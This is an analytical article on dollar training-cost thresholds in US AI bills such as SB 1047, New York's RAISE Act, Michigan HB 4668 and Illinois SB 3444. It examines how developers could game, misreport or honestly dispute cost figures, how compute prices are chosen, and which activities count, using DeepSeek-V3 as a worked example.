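# Gaming and verifying dollar training-cost thresholds in AI law

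## What a training-cost threshold is and which laws have used one

An AI law with a training-cost threshold applies only to developers that spend more than a set amount on training, usually $100 million. It typically requires them to publish a safety plan, keep records of their tests and report serious incidents. California's legislature passed a bill with such a threshold in 2024, and New York's passed another in 2025. Legislators in Michigan and Illinois have also introduced bills with one.

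A training-cost threshold is a rough but sensible test. These bills deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the models most likely to be capable of that have also been among the most expensive to train. A high threshold leaves out university labs and small companies, and nobody has to judge how dangerous a particular model is. But outsiders cannot simply look up what a model cost to train, and both bills that reached a governor's desk left the developer to calculate it.

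### What the money buys

A model of this kind is essentially a huge list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats the process many times. A training run is one complete job of this kind, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months.

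Large models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text or other data from a vast general collection. Later stages can include fine-tuning, which continues the process on additional data, usually a smaller and more selective set. They can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts score. A law that mentions only "training" leaves it unclear whether these later stages count. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* resolves this for computing power by including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in the total.

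Compute is the amount of computing work that all this takes. One measure is FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. US laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) usually set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The other measure is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. Cloud companies generally rent out chips by the hour, so chip-hours can be converted into dollars.

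A training run's cost can be estimated from the number of operations it uses. Suppose a chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, and the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, a percentage called its utilization. Each chip then completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or twenty thousand chips running for nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, which is above a $100 million threshold. At $1.40, training the same model costs $97 million and falls below it.

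### Five choices behind one number

Besides the dollar figure, whoever drafts a cost threshold has to decide which activities count, how to price them, whose spending to include, what period to cover, and who calculates the total.

A few words can determine which activities count toward the cost. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed defined "compute cost" as only the cost of compute in "the final training run of a model". An earlier Senate print of the bill used the broader phrase "compute used in training a model". A developer that ran months of trial jobs before the final run could have exceeded the threshold under the earlier print but not under the version that passed.

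The drafters mostly valued computing power at cloud market prices, since a developer that owns its chips has no rental bill. California's SB 1047, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used average cloud prices at the start of training. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses prevailing US cloud prices at the time the developer used the computing power.

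A threshold can also apply to a single model or to a whole company. Under SB 1047, a single model had to exceed the threshold. The Michigan bill adds up the costs of a company's models, but only if at least one cost $5 million or more. A company that trained thirty models at $4 million each would have spent $120 million and still not be covered.

Thresholds based on total spending can cover different periods. Michigan's total covers the preceding 12 months, so a company that trains a new $10 million model every two months reaches only $60 million in any one year, however long it continues. New York's 2025 text had a running total with no time limit, so a company that kept spending at that rate would eventually reach $100 million.

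SB 1047 left the developer to calculate the training cost, using the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer". New York's 2025 text had nearly the same wording but referred to "the person doing the training". The Michigan bill doesn't say who calculates the cost, but in practice the developer would, since it holds the records of its own chip-hours.

### Five texts and where they stand

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, also sets a $100 million threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a much higher threshold, which applies to a company's total spending on AI development rather than the cost of a model.

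| Text | Trigger | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations **and** over $100 million for one model; a separate limb for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations **and** over $100 million; or over $5 million for a model distilled from such a model | Amendment of March 27, 2026 replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue test |
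| Michigan HB 4668 (2025) | At least $5 million for one model **and** at least $100 million across models in 12 months; no operations test | Not law; last recorded in a House committee, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Over 10^26 operations **or** over $100 million | Not law; back in the Senate's Assignments committee since May 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26 operations, **and** over 36 months at least $1 billion of AI development spending and over $50 million of revenue; a top tier at $10 billion and $5 billion | Not law; introduced in the House in July 2026 |

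Which models a law covers depends partly on whether it joins its cost and operation thresholds with "and" or "or". A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million would fall outside SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act, because both required a large cost as well as a large operation count, and $90 million was too low. The same model would be a frontier model under SB 3444, where meeting either threshold is enough. HB 4668 would cover the company only if it spent another $10 million training other models in the same 12 months.

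The "and" version also loosens without any change to the law if computing gets cheaper, because a developer avoids coverage by being under either threshold. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $139 million one year may cost $97 million a few years later. SB 1047 would have added slightly to this effect, since its $100 million threshold was to rise with consumer prices each year from 2026.

Meeting New York's $5 million threshold did not by itself subject a company to the duties in the 2025 text. The threshold targeted distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which must have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a student that cost $6 million to train would therefore have met the $5 million threshold but had no duties.

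New York is also the only place where a training-cost threshold became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced its contents, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which the law firm Alston & Bird gave as March 19, 2026. If that is right, the $100 million test was nominally in force for about a week. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

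New York's public explanation for dropping the cost test was that the act lacked specificity, not that developers could game the test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, which objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". New York therefore aligned the act with California's SB 53, which became law after SB 1047 had failed. Both laws now combine the 10^26-operation threshold with annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Revenue has a practical advantage because companies already have to calculate it for other purposes.

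The remaining three bills have not got far:

- **Michigan.** The Judiciary committee reported HB 4668 without amendment in September 2025. The House then sent it to Communications and Technology and, a week later, to Regulatory Reform, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). LegiList's *HB 4668*, a tracker page, has it going back to Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026. The duties in the bill were supposed to begin on January 1 of that year.
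- **Illinois.** SB 3444 ran through a series of extended committee deadlines and returned to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It had not passed either chamber.
- **Congress.** Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records. It came out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A month later one member was still pressing for a committee markup in September, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported. By September 17, House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer and none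 had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

All three belong to legislative sessions that end around the turn of the year, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

None of the five texts has a training-cost test in force today, and neither does SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Other states and countries may have laws that do. The federal bill comes closest to being a live proposal. It would let the official in charge raise its thresholds, including the one for spending, by regulation but not lower them.

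### Avoidance, misreporting and honest disagreement

A developer can end up below a line for quite different reasons, and a regulator ought to respond to them differently.

Avoidance means keeping a training run's cost under the threshold while reporting it truthfully. For example, a developer might plan a run that would cost $104 million by the law's method, then train on 10% less data. The cost falls to about $94 million, so the law does not apply and the developer has broken no rule. Whether this defeats the law's purpose depends on what the developer gave up, and a model trained on 10% less data may be nearly as capable as the one originally planned.

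Misreporting means stating a cost that the law's own method of calculation does not support. Suppose the same developer carries out the full $104 million run but records its cost as $80 million, because that is what its cloud supplier charged after a discount. New York's 2025 formula used average published market prices, so the $80 million figure would be wrong even if every invoice were genuine. The error could be deliberate or careless. It could also go unnoticed, because under the 2025 text a developer that placed itself below the threshold did not have to file its calculation with anyone, and the only record might have been an internal memo.

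Sometimes the wording supports two answers. HB 4668 covers a person that has developed, "within the immediately preceding 12 months", models whose computing cost at least $100 million in total. A developer might finish its only model this month after 18 months of work, having used $70 million of computing in the first six months and $40 million in the last twelve. If the window applies to when the developer finished the model, the count is $110 million and the law covers the developer. If it applies to when the developer used the computing, the count is $40 million and the law does not cover it. The first reading looks a little more natural, but a competent lawyer could defend either, and a developer that openly chooses the lower figure is not cheating.

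The word "reasonably" in the California and New York texts widens this category. To challenge a developer's figure, a regulator would presumably have to show that the assessment was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that another method gives a higher number. Three defensible readings that each take 15 percent off the running total would reduce the cost of a $160 million run to $98 million. No single step looks like misreporting, and it's not obvious whether to call the result misreporting either.

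### When a developer wants a high number

So far the developer has wanted its number to be low. Under SB 3444 it could want the opposite.

The Illinois bill would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" involving weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The shield applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and, in most cases, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Because these are only conditions of the shield, a developer that crosses the threshold gains the option of protection and takes on hardly any new obligation.

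*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the state of mind behind the harm.

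The dollar figure hardly matters for a developer well above 10^26 operations, because the operation count already qualifies its model. A developer below that count has an incentive to overstate its costs. Suppose it trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a fair estimate of the cost is $85 million. If it can get the figure above $100 million, its model counts as a frontier model and it gains a possible defence against a ruinous lawsuit. The bill would make that fairly easy because it doesn't define "compute cost". It doesn't specify what prices to use, what period to cover, which activities to include or who should make the assessment. The developer could add its abandoned runs and small experiments, and price everything at the highest published rate instead of the average.

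A developer would have to rely on an inflated figure in court after a disaster, and the injured people suing it would have every reason to demand the records behind that figure. Under the other bills, people with a motive to check might never see a figure that is too low.

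## The price put on computing power

Under these laws, a training cost is an amount of computing multiplied by a price. The amount comes from the developer's own logs and the price from the cloud market. That market has many prices to choose from, and a difference of a few dimes per chip-hour can decide whether a law applies.

Nvidia's exact rating for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second. At that rating and 40 percent utilization, the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 an hour. It falls below a $100 million threshold only if the price is under about $1.42 an hour.

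### What a market price rules out

A developer's actual bill for that run could easily be under $100 million even when the market price is $2 an hour. A large customer might negotiate a 35 percent discount and pay $91 million. A cloud company that has invested in the developer might give it $60 million in free credits, leaving $80 million to pay. If the developer owns its chips, its only costs are electricity, upkeep and depreciation. If it has an affiliate that runs a cloud business, the group can set any internal rate it likes (a transfer price), and at $1.10 an hour the run costs $77 million.

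Neither SB 1047 nor the 2025 RAISE Act used any of these figures. AGORA's copy of SB 1047 values the computing at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", so the run counts as costing $140 million however the developer got its chips. New York's formula works the same way, but an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defines compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute". A company that owns its chips could argue that it paid for hardware, not compute. That argument looks weak because the same sentence requires the calculation to use market prices.

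SB 1047's drafters also used market prices for damages. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi welcomed an amendment that tied damages to average compute prices rather than to what a developer claimed to have spent. This seemed to thezvi a good way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging internal charges so that a hit appears to lose money.

Using a market price can also help a developer that overpaid. Suppose it signed a contract at $1.80 an hour and the market average then fell to $1.40 before training began. It would pay $126 million for its 70 million chip-hours, but the formula would count only $98 million, so it could truthfully report that it is below the $100 million threshold and not covered.

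### Which prices go into the average

Neither text specifies which chips, providers or types of contract belong in the average. That left a lot of room for different estimates in 2024, even among people with no threshold to stay under. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour, a price they called "rather optimistic". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also reached $70 million in a rough calculation that thezvi cites, or $110 million with the older A100 chip. The estimates fell on both sides of the $100 million that California was about to write into its bill.

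The $70 million figure in Heim and Koessler's paper also depends on more than the hourly price. At $1.80 per chip-hour, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours. To perform 10^26 operations in those hours, the chips would have to run at about 72 percent of the speed given above, which would be very high for a large training run, or use a faster kind of arithmetic.

The faster kind is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers have commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers, which take up 16 binary digits each. The H100 can process 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, at twice the speed. The run still performs the same number of operations, but if utilization stays at 40 percent, it takes 35 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. The cost at $2 an hour drops to $70 million, and the hourly price at which the run crosses the threshold rises from $1.42 to about $2.85. The saving is real, and a developer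 might want it even if there were no legal threshold.

Rental prices in late 2026 were well above $2 an hour. For the H100 in mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 on an index of completed rentals and a preliminary median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. For the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reported two indexes in early December. The price provider Ornn's index was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months before, and the research firm SemiAnalysis's was $6.62, up from $5.52. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a third reading of $9.52, from November 28.

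The table applies each price to the same 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. For the B200 it uses Nvidia's rating of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in 8-bit.

| Chip and price measure | Price per chip-hour | Cost in 16-bit | Cost in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, round figure | $2.00 | $140 million | $70 million |
| H100, completed rentals, October | $2.74 | $192 million | $96 million |
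| H100, advertised median, October | $3.53 | $248 million | $124 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis, early September | $5.52 | $170 million | $85 million |
| B200, Ornn, early September | $6.38 | $197 million | $98 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis, early December | $6.62 | $204 million | $102 million |
| B200, Ornn, early December | $8.92 | $275 million | $138 million |
| B200, implied price, November 28 | $9.52 | $294 million | $147 million |

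In 16-bit arithmetic the choice of price makes no difference, because every row is over $100 million. In 8-bit it decides the matter.

EconoTimes cautions that the two October prices for the H100 rest on different data and time windows, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. But a developer has to use some price, and either looks defensible. California's phrase "average market prices" fits an index of completed rentals quite well, and using that index gives a training cost of $96 million. New York's "average *published* market prices" sounds more like providers' advertised rates, which give $124 million, though a developer could reply that the rental index is published too.

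The start date matters at least as much. On both B200 indexes, an 8-bit run would cost less than $100 million if it began in early September and more than $100 million if it began in early December. The mid-2024 version of SB 1047 that thezvi quotes referred to prices "at the time of training". The final text said "at the start of training", which is more specific but leaves unclear what counts as the start. A developer that trains for a week on a few hundred chips, pauses, and resumes two months later on thousands could argue for either date, and would prefer the earlier one if prices were rising.

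The price also depends on which chip is used to calculate it. SB 1047 called for the price of "a quantity of computing power", measured in operations, not the price of hours on a particular machine. A developer that trained on B200s in December could therefore argue for using the price of 10^26 operations on H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic, that would lower the figure from $102 million, the lowest December figure for the B200, to $96 million. The comparison is a bit unfair because the H100 price is from October, and EconoTimes reports that H100 prices were rising again in late November. A regulator might also consider it unreasonable to use the price of a chip the developer didn't train on. But a company that trains on chips it designed and doesn't rent out has to use some substitute of this kind, because those chips have no market price.

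Contract length is harder to determine from public data. A cloud company charges one rate for a chip on demand, usually a lower one if it can take the chip back at short notice, and another if the customer reserves thousands of chips for months. A developer training a very large model would normally reserve, but the prices of big reservations are mostly private. 吳 (2026) reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that S&P Global launched a set of daily US prices on December 1, 2026, covering only on-demand and interruptible contracts. The set has 16 prices because it covers four Nvidia chips under both kinds of contract, each priced per chip-hour and per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. A future law could name one of the 16 as an independent, published American price. However, that price would not be for the kind of contract that large developers mostly use, and the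 market has yet to adopt the new prices.

Chip-hours are the natural unit for pricing training. But in reinforcement learning the model generates a lot of text as it attempts its tasks, and a developer might try to price that part by the token if that were cheaper. The choice of unit could change the calculated cost, since Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Neither text defines "cloud compute", so it is unclear whether a token price counts as a price for it.

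The average price also depends on which providers it includes. Unlike New York's and Michigan's formulas, SB 1047 didn't limit the average to American providers, so a developer in California could perhaps have included cheaper providers abroad. The developer could also have given small discount providers the same weight as the largest ones, or left the largest out.

The word "reasonably" sets some limit on the price a developer can use. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a page that tracks more than 35 providers, has listed one version of the H100 for as little as $0.158 an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost $11 million. But this is the cheapest offer on the page, and nobody could rent twenty thousand chips at that rate, so a developer that used it would be misreporting.

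The texts give little help in choosing between that figure and the $2.74 index. From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the operation count, but its definition of a covered model still left the pricing to the developer. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) accept that developers will have to estimate some costs, and suggest that regulators publish guidance on methods and acceptable margins of error. A regulator could go further and publish the price itself.

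### Michigan's price at the time of use

The Michigan Legislature's HB 4668 prices computing at the time the developer used it, so calculating the cost of a long run requires a series of prices. Suppose a developer spreads the 8-bit B200 run evenly from early September to early December 2026, which would take about 7,000 chips, and prices rise steadily over the period. At the starting price, the run costs $85 million on the SemiAnalysis index and $98 million on Ornn's, both below $100 million. By Michigan's method, it costs about $94 million on the SemiAnalysis index and about $118 million on Ornn's, so whether it exceeds $100 million depends on the index used.

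Michigan's rule gives developers no reason to start training early just to lock in a low price. It also follows the market more closely, since the developer's counted cost rises or falls with rental prices during the run. But nobody can know the total in advance. That would have been a serious problem in California, where some duties applied before training began and a developer had to know at the outset whether its model was covered. It is less of a problem in Michigan because HB 4668 applies to companies that have already developed their models.

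HB 4668 uses "prevailing" instead of "average" and doesn't define it. It could refer to the mean, the median or the rate that most customers pay. But the bill has no clause about the developer's reasonable assessment, so in a dispute a court could presumably decide for itself what the prevailing price was.

### Does a lower count mean a weaker model?

There is a well-known argument that developers can't easily get around a threshold based on training. Heim and Koessler make it about thresholds measured in operations, and it runs roughly like this:

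1. For a given model design and training method, a model's capabilities depend directly on how much compute goes into training it.
2. More capable models generally pose greater risks.
3. So a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a less capable and less risky model.
4. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but they arrive gradually, as ordinary technical progress and not as a way around the law.

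If all this holds, a developer that trains less to avoid the law still more or less serves the law's purpose. The paper contrasts this with benchmark scores, which a developer might be able to adjust without making the model much less capable.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they don't rely heavily on the second premise. The fourth is easier to dispute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe techniques that reduce training compute while preserving or even improving a model's capabilities. Reusing an existing model, for example, can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. A developer can adopt such a technique deliberately to stay under a threshold, which is hard to see as ordinary technical progress. The first premise still holds, but only because it holds the training method fixed, which no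 law does.

With a threshold in dollars, the argument fails earlier, at the third step, which assumes that a developer can lower the count only by doing less computing. A dollar count is chip-hours multiplied by price, so valuing the same chip-hours at $1.40 each instead of $2 cuts the cost by 30 percent without changing the model. To cut an operation count by 30 percent, the developer would have to leave out 30 percent of the training.

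Heim and Koessler never applied their argument to dollars, so none of this refutes it. They compare eleven possible metrics and rate training compute "high" for difficulty of circumvention, but dollar cost is not among the eleven. They treat cost as something that rises with compute, since 10^26 operations cost about ten times as much as 10^25, and conclude that a compute threshold spares small companies. The tenfold ratio holds as long as both runs have the same price per operation. They also point out that cheaper computing does not reduce the risk from a model trained with a given number of operations. A lower price can therefore exempt a model from a dollar threshold without making it less risky.

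One point in favor of the dollar test is that a regulator could set the price of computing power. If a law named a single published price and a date, a developer could lower its counted cost only by using fewer chip-hours. Most of Heim and Koessler's argument would then apply again, but not all of it, because 8-bit arithmetic and better utilization save chip-hours without reducing the number of operations.

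Choosing a lower price can reduce a run's calculated cost only by a limited amount. Around the start of December 2026, the highest of the three B200 prices was about 44 percent above the lowest. A run that costs $144 million at the highest price could therefore cost about $100 million at the lowest, but none of the three would bring a $300 million run down to $100 million. In 2024, thezvi expected the biggest models to soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy, and thought the dollar test might therefore make little practical difference. The developers with most to gain from a favourable price are those somewhat behind the leaders.

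### Adding a test based on operations

A law can pair the dollar threshold with one based on operations, which no price assumption can change. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act did this, but they covered a model only if it met both thresholds. The operations test could therefore exempt more models, but could not bring in any that the dollar test left out.

An earlier version of SB 1047 covered a model that used 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. When the amendment replaced this with 10^26 operations *and* $100 million, thezvi wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," reasoning that computing would soon be so cheap that the dollar test would always be the harder one to meet.

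At late-2026 prices, every training run above 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic costs well over $100 million. The operation count alone therefore determines whether such a run meets the legal threshold, and a developer gains nothing by understating the price of computing power. The dollar test can still be decisive for runs in 8-bit arithmetic. At the prices in the October index of completed rentals, a developer using H100s could exceed 10^26 operations by about 4 percent before its cost reached $100 million.

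The "and" was added to assure universities and small companies that the bill would not reach them. Even thezvi, who disliked the change, thought it ended complaints that it would.

Casper and colleagues recommend applying the rules when a developer exceeds either the cost or the compute threshold, rather than requiring both. They note that a developer can change one without the other through its choice of data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data from people is expensive and takes none. A developer that shifted toward one kind to get under one threshold would risk exceeding the other. This example doesn't apply directly to SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, which counted only the cost of computing, so payments to human writers would not have appeared in either total. Under those texts, cost and compute could diverge because of the price of computing power or the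 type of arithmetic used.

They also see each threshold as a safeguard against errors or fraud in the other. A developer that buys services from another company's model may not know how many operations those services took, but it will have an invoice. In other cases the operation count is more reliable than the cost. If either threshold alone is enough to cover a model, a developer gains nothing by valuing its 10^26-operation run at $96 million, because the operation count covers the model anyway.

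The price would still matter for smaller runs. In 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, $100 million bought about 5.2 × 10^25 operations at the October index price and about 4 × 10^25 at the advertised median. A model trained with a number of operations between those two figures is below the operation threshold, so under an "or" test it is covered only if the advertised price is used.

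## Which activities count as training cost

Two estimates of a model's training cost can differ by tens of millions of dollars, even if both use a price of $2 per chip-hour, when one counts only the run that produced the finished model and the other counts everything the developer tried while developing it.

### Four meanings of "training cost"

People use the phrase for at least four different amounts:

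1. The final run, meaning the pretraining run that produced the released model.
2. The final run plus later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
3. All the computing behind one model. This adds failed runs, experiments, and the computing that other models used to write synthetic data (machine-generated training material).
4. The developer's whole development budget, which covers all its models and also includes salaries, purchased data and security.

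Suppose a developer spends $70 million on pretraining, $15 million on later training, and $40 million on experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. The final run costs $70 million, or $85 million if later training counts, but all the computing behind the model costs $125 million. Only that total exceeds a $100 million threshold. Under New York's final-run wording, this developer could have truthfully claimed to be at least $15 million below the threshold.

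When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so later training added little to the total. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation.

Leading laboratories publish very little that would let an outsider measure these gaps. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of recent reasoning models to have shared detailed information about how it divides its computing. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, they had to guess from step counts and batch sizes that one kind of fine-tuning used about 1 percent as much compute as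 pretraining.

The available figures often measure different things. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million and another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, at $0.53 million. The MiniMax figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and leaves out the earlier stage of continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

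DeepSeek broke down its training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the rest of the training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

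The reported chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from the size of the model and its training data, which is within about 10 percent of the reported number. The paper's cost estimate is only $2.9 million, or roughly $1.16 per chip-hour.

So the $5.576 million isn't a false figure, but it is a narrow one. DeepSeek states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, developers train versions of a model with and without some feature to see what the feature contributes.)

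Some of those experiments appear later in the same report, with enough detail to estimate their size. To test two design features, DeepSeek trained four small models on 1.33 trillion tokens each and four large ones on 540 to 578 billion each. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for every weight that the model actively uses. By that rule, the eight runs took about 11 percent as many operations as V3's pretraining. At V3's efficiency, they would have taken about 290,000 chip-hours, or $0.6 million, not counting any experiments that DeepSeek didn't publish.

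DeepSeek later published chip-hours for R1, its reasoning model, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a preliminary version called R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and R1 itself on the same chips for about 80 hours, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to create data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $0.29 million at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

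| Work counted | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2.66 million | $5.33 million |
| Plus V3's later training | 2.79 million | $5.58 million |
| Plus R1's additional training | 2.94 million | $5.87 million |
| Plus the eight test models (rough estimate) | 3.22 million | $6.45 million |
| Plus all other research, failed runs and staff | No figure in either paper | No figure in either paper |

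The missing last row could be larger than all the others together. *DeepLoop* (2026), a small academic project, used about 3,700 chip-hours for the experiments it reported and another 7,000 for exploratory runs it left out. With the same ratio of unreported to reported computing, V3 would have cost $16 million. But a project made up of many small tests is a poor guide to a company training one very large model.

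Casper, Bailey and Schreier use V3 as an example of a reported cost that omits a teacher model, R1. The DeepSeek papers only partly support this. DeepSeek did generate V3's reasoning examples with "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", and the $5.576 million reported for V3 doesn't appear to include the cost of training that model. But R1 was based on V3's base model, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) confirms. If the internal model was the R1 that DeepSeek later released, it pretrained the V3 base, trained R1 from it, and then used R1's output to finish V3.

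Training R1 from scratch would have cost about $5.6 million, nearly all of it for the V3 base model. Adding that whole sum to V3's cost would count the same pretraining twice. If the pretraining is counted once, R1 adds about $0.3 million, or 5 percent. Leaving out the teacher model, R1, therefore understates V3's cost, but probably only slightly, and the excluded research may well matter more.

That conclusion depends on which version of R1 DeepSeek used. The V3 report predates R1's release and gives no further detail about the internal model. If DeepSeek used an earlier version built on a different base model, that version's cost is unknown.

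R1 also shows how inaccurate outside estimates can be. Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that about 20 percent of R1's compute went to training after the base model, but DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures imply about 5 percent.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting cost and compute. They want rules that leave few openings for gaming, don't discourage developers from reducing risk, and work the same way across companies and countries. Besides the chips used in the final training run, they would count payments for data, services bought from another company's model, and the computing used for teacher models. They would exempt work that only makes a model safer. Developers would also itemize their totals, including any estimates.

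The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, prefers a narrower count. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute counts operations and gives no dollar figures. The brief excludes discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that the finished model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also excludes recomputation, where a chip repeats a calculation to save memory, and any separately trained model that only works alongside the main one. It allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. It doesn't mention synthetic data.

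The EU's AI Act has no dollar threshold either. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the European Commission has had to decide which operations count. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the broad rule that all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities counts. That includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights must also include the computing used to produce them.

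The guidelines do not require developers to count the cost of evaluations, failed experiments, research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, or the training of a teacher model.

The three methods would give different totals for DeepSeek-V3. The Forum's method would give roughly DeepSeek's own figure of 2.788 million chip-hours. The Commission's would add the computing used to generate R1's examples for V3, including the rejected ones, but not the computing used to train R1. Casper and colleagues would count R1's training as well.

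Counting the computing used to generate training data can greatly increase the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the computing. Language models trained with reinforcement learning also generate their own training material, but the ratio of generation to training is much lower.

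### A discarded branch, a purchased dataset and safety work

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model side by side, spends $20 million on the weaker one and drops it. The Forum leaves out the $20 million. The Commission does too, if the dropped version contributed only lessons for the staff. If the developer instead averages the two versions' weights, the Commission counts both. Casper and colleagues' aim of preventing gaming is a reason to count the dropped version too, since the developer itself decides which work to call discarded.

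Leaving out discarded training makes good sense if the count is meant to measure what the finished model can do. It makes less sense if the threshold is also meant to spare small companies, because a company that can afford to discard $20 million of training isn't small.

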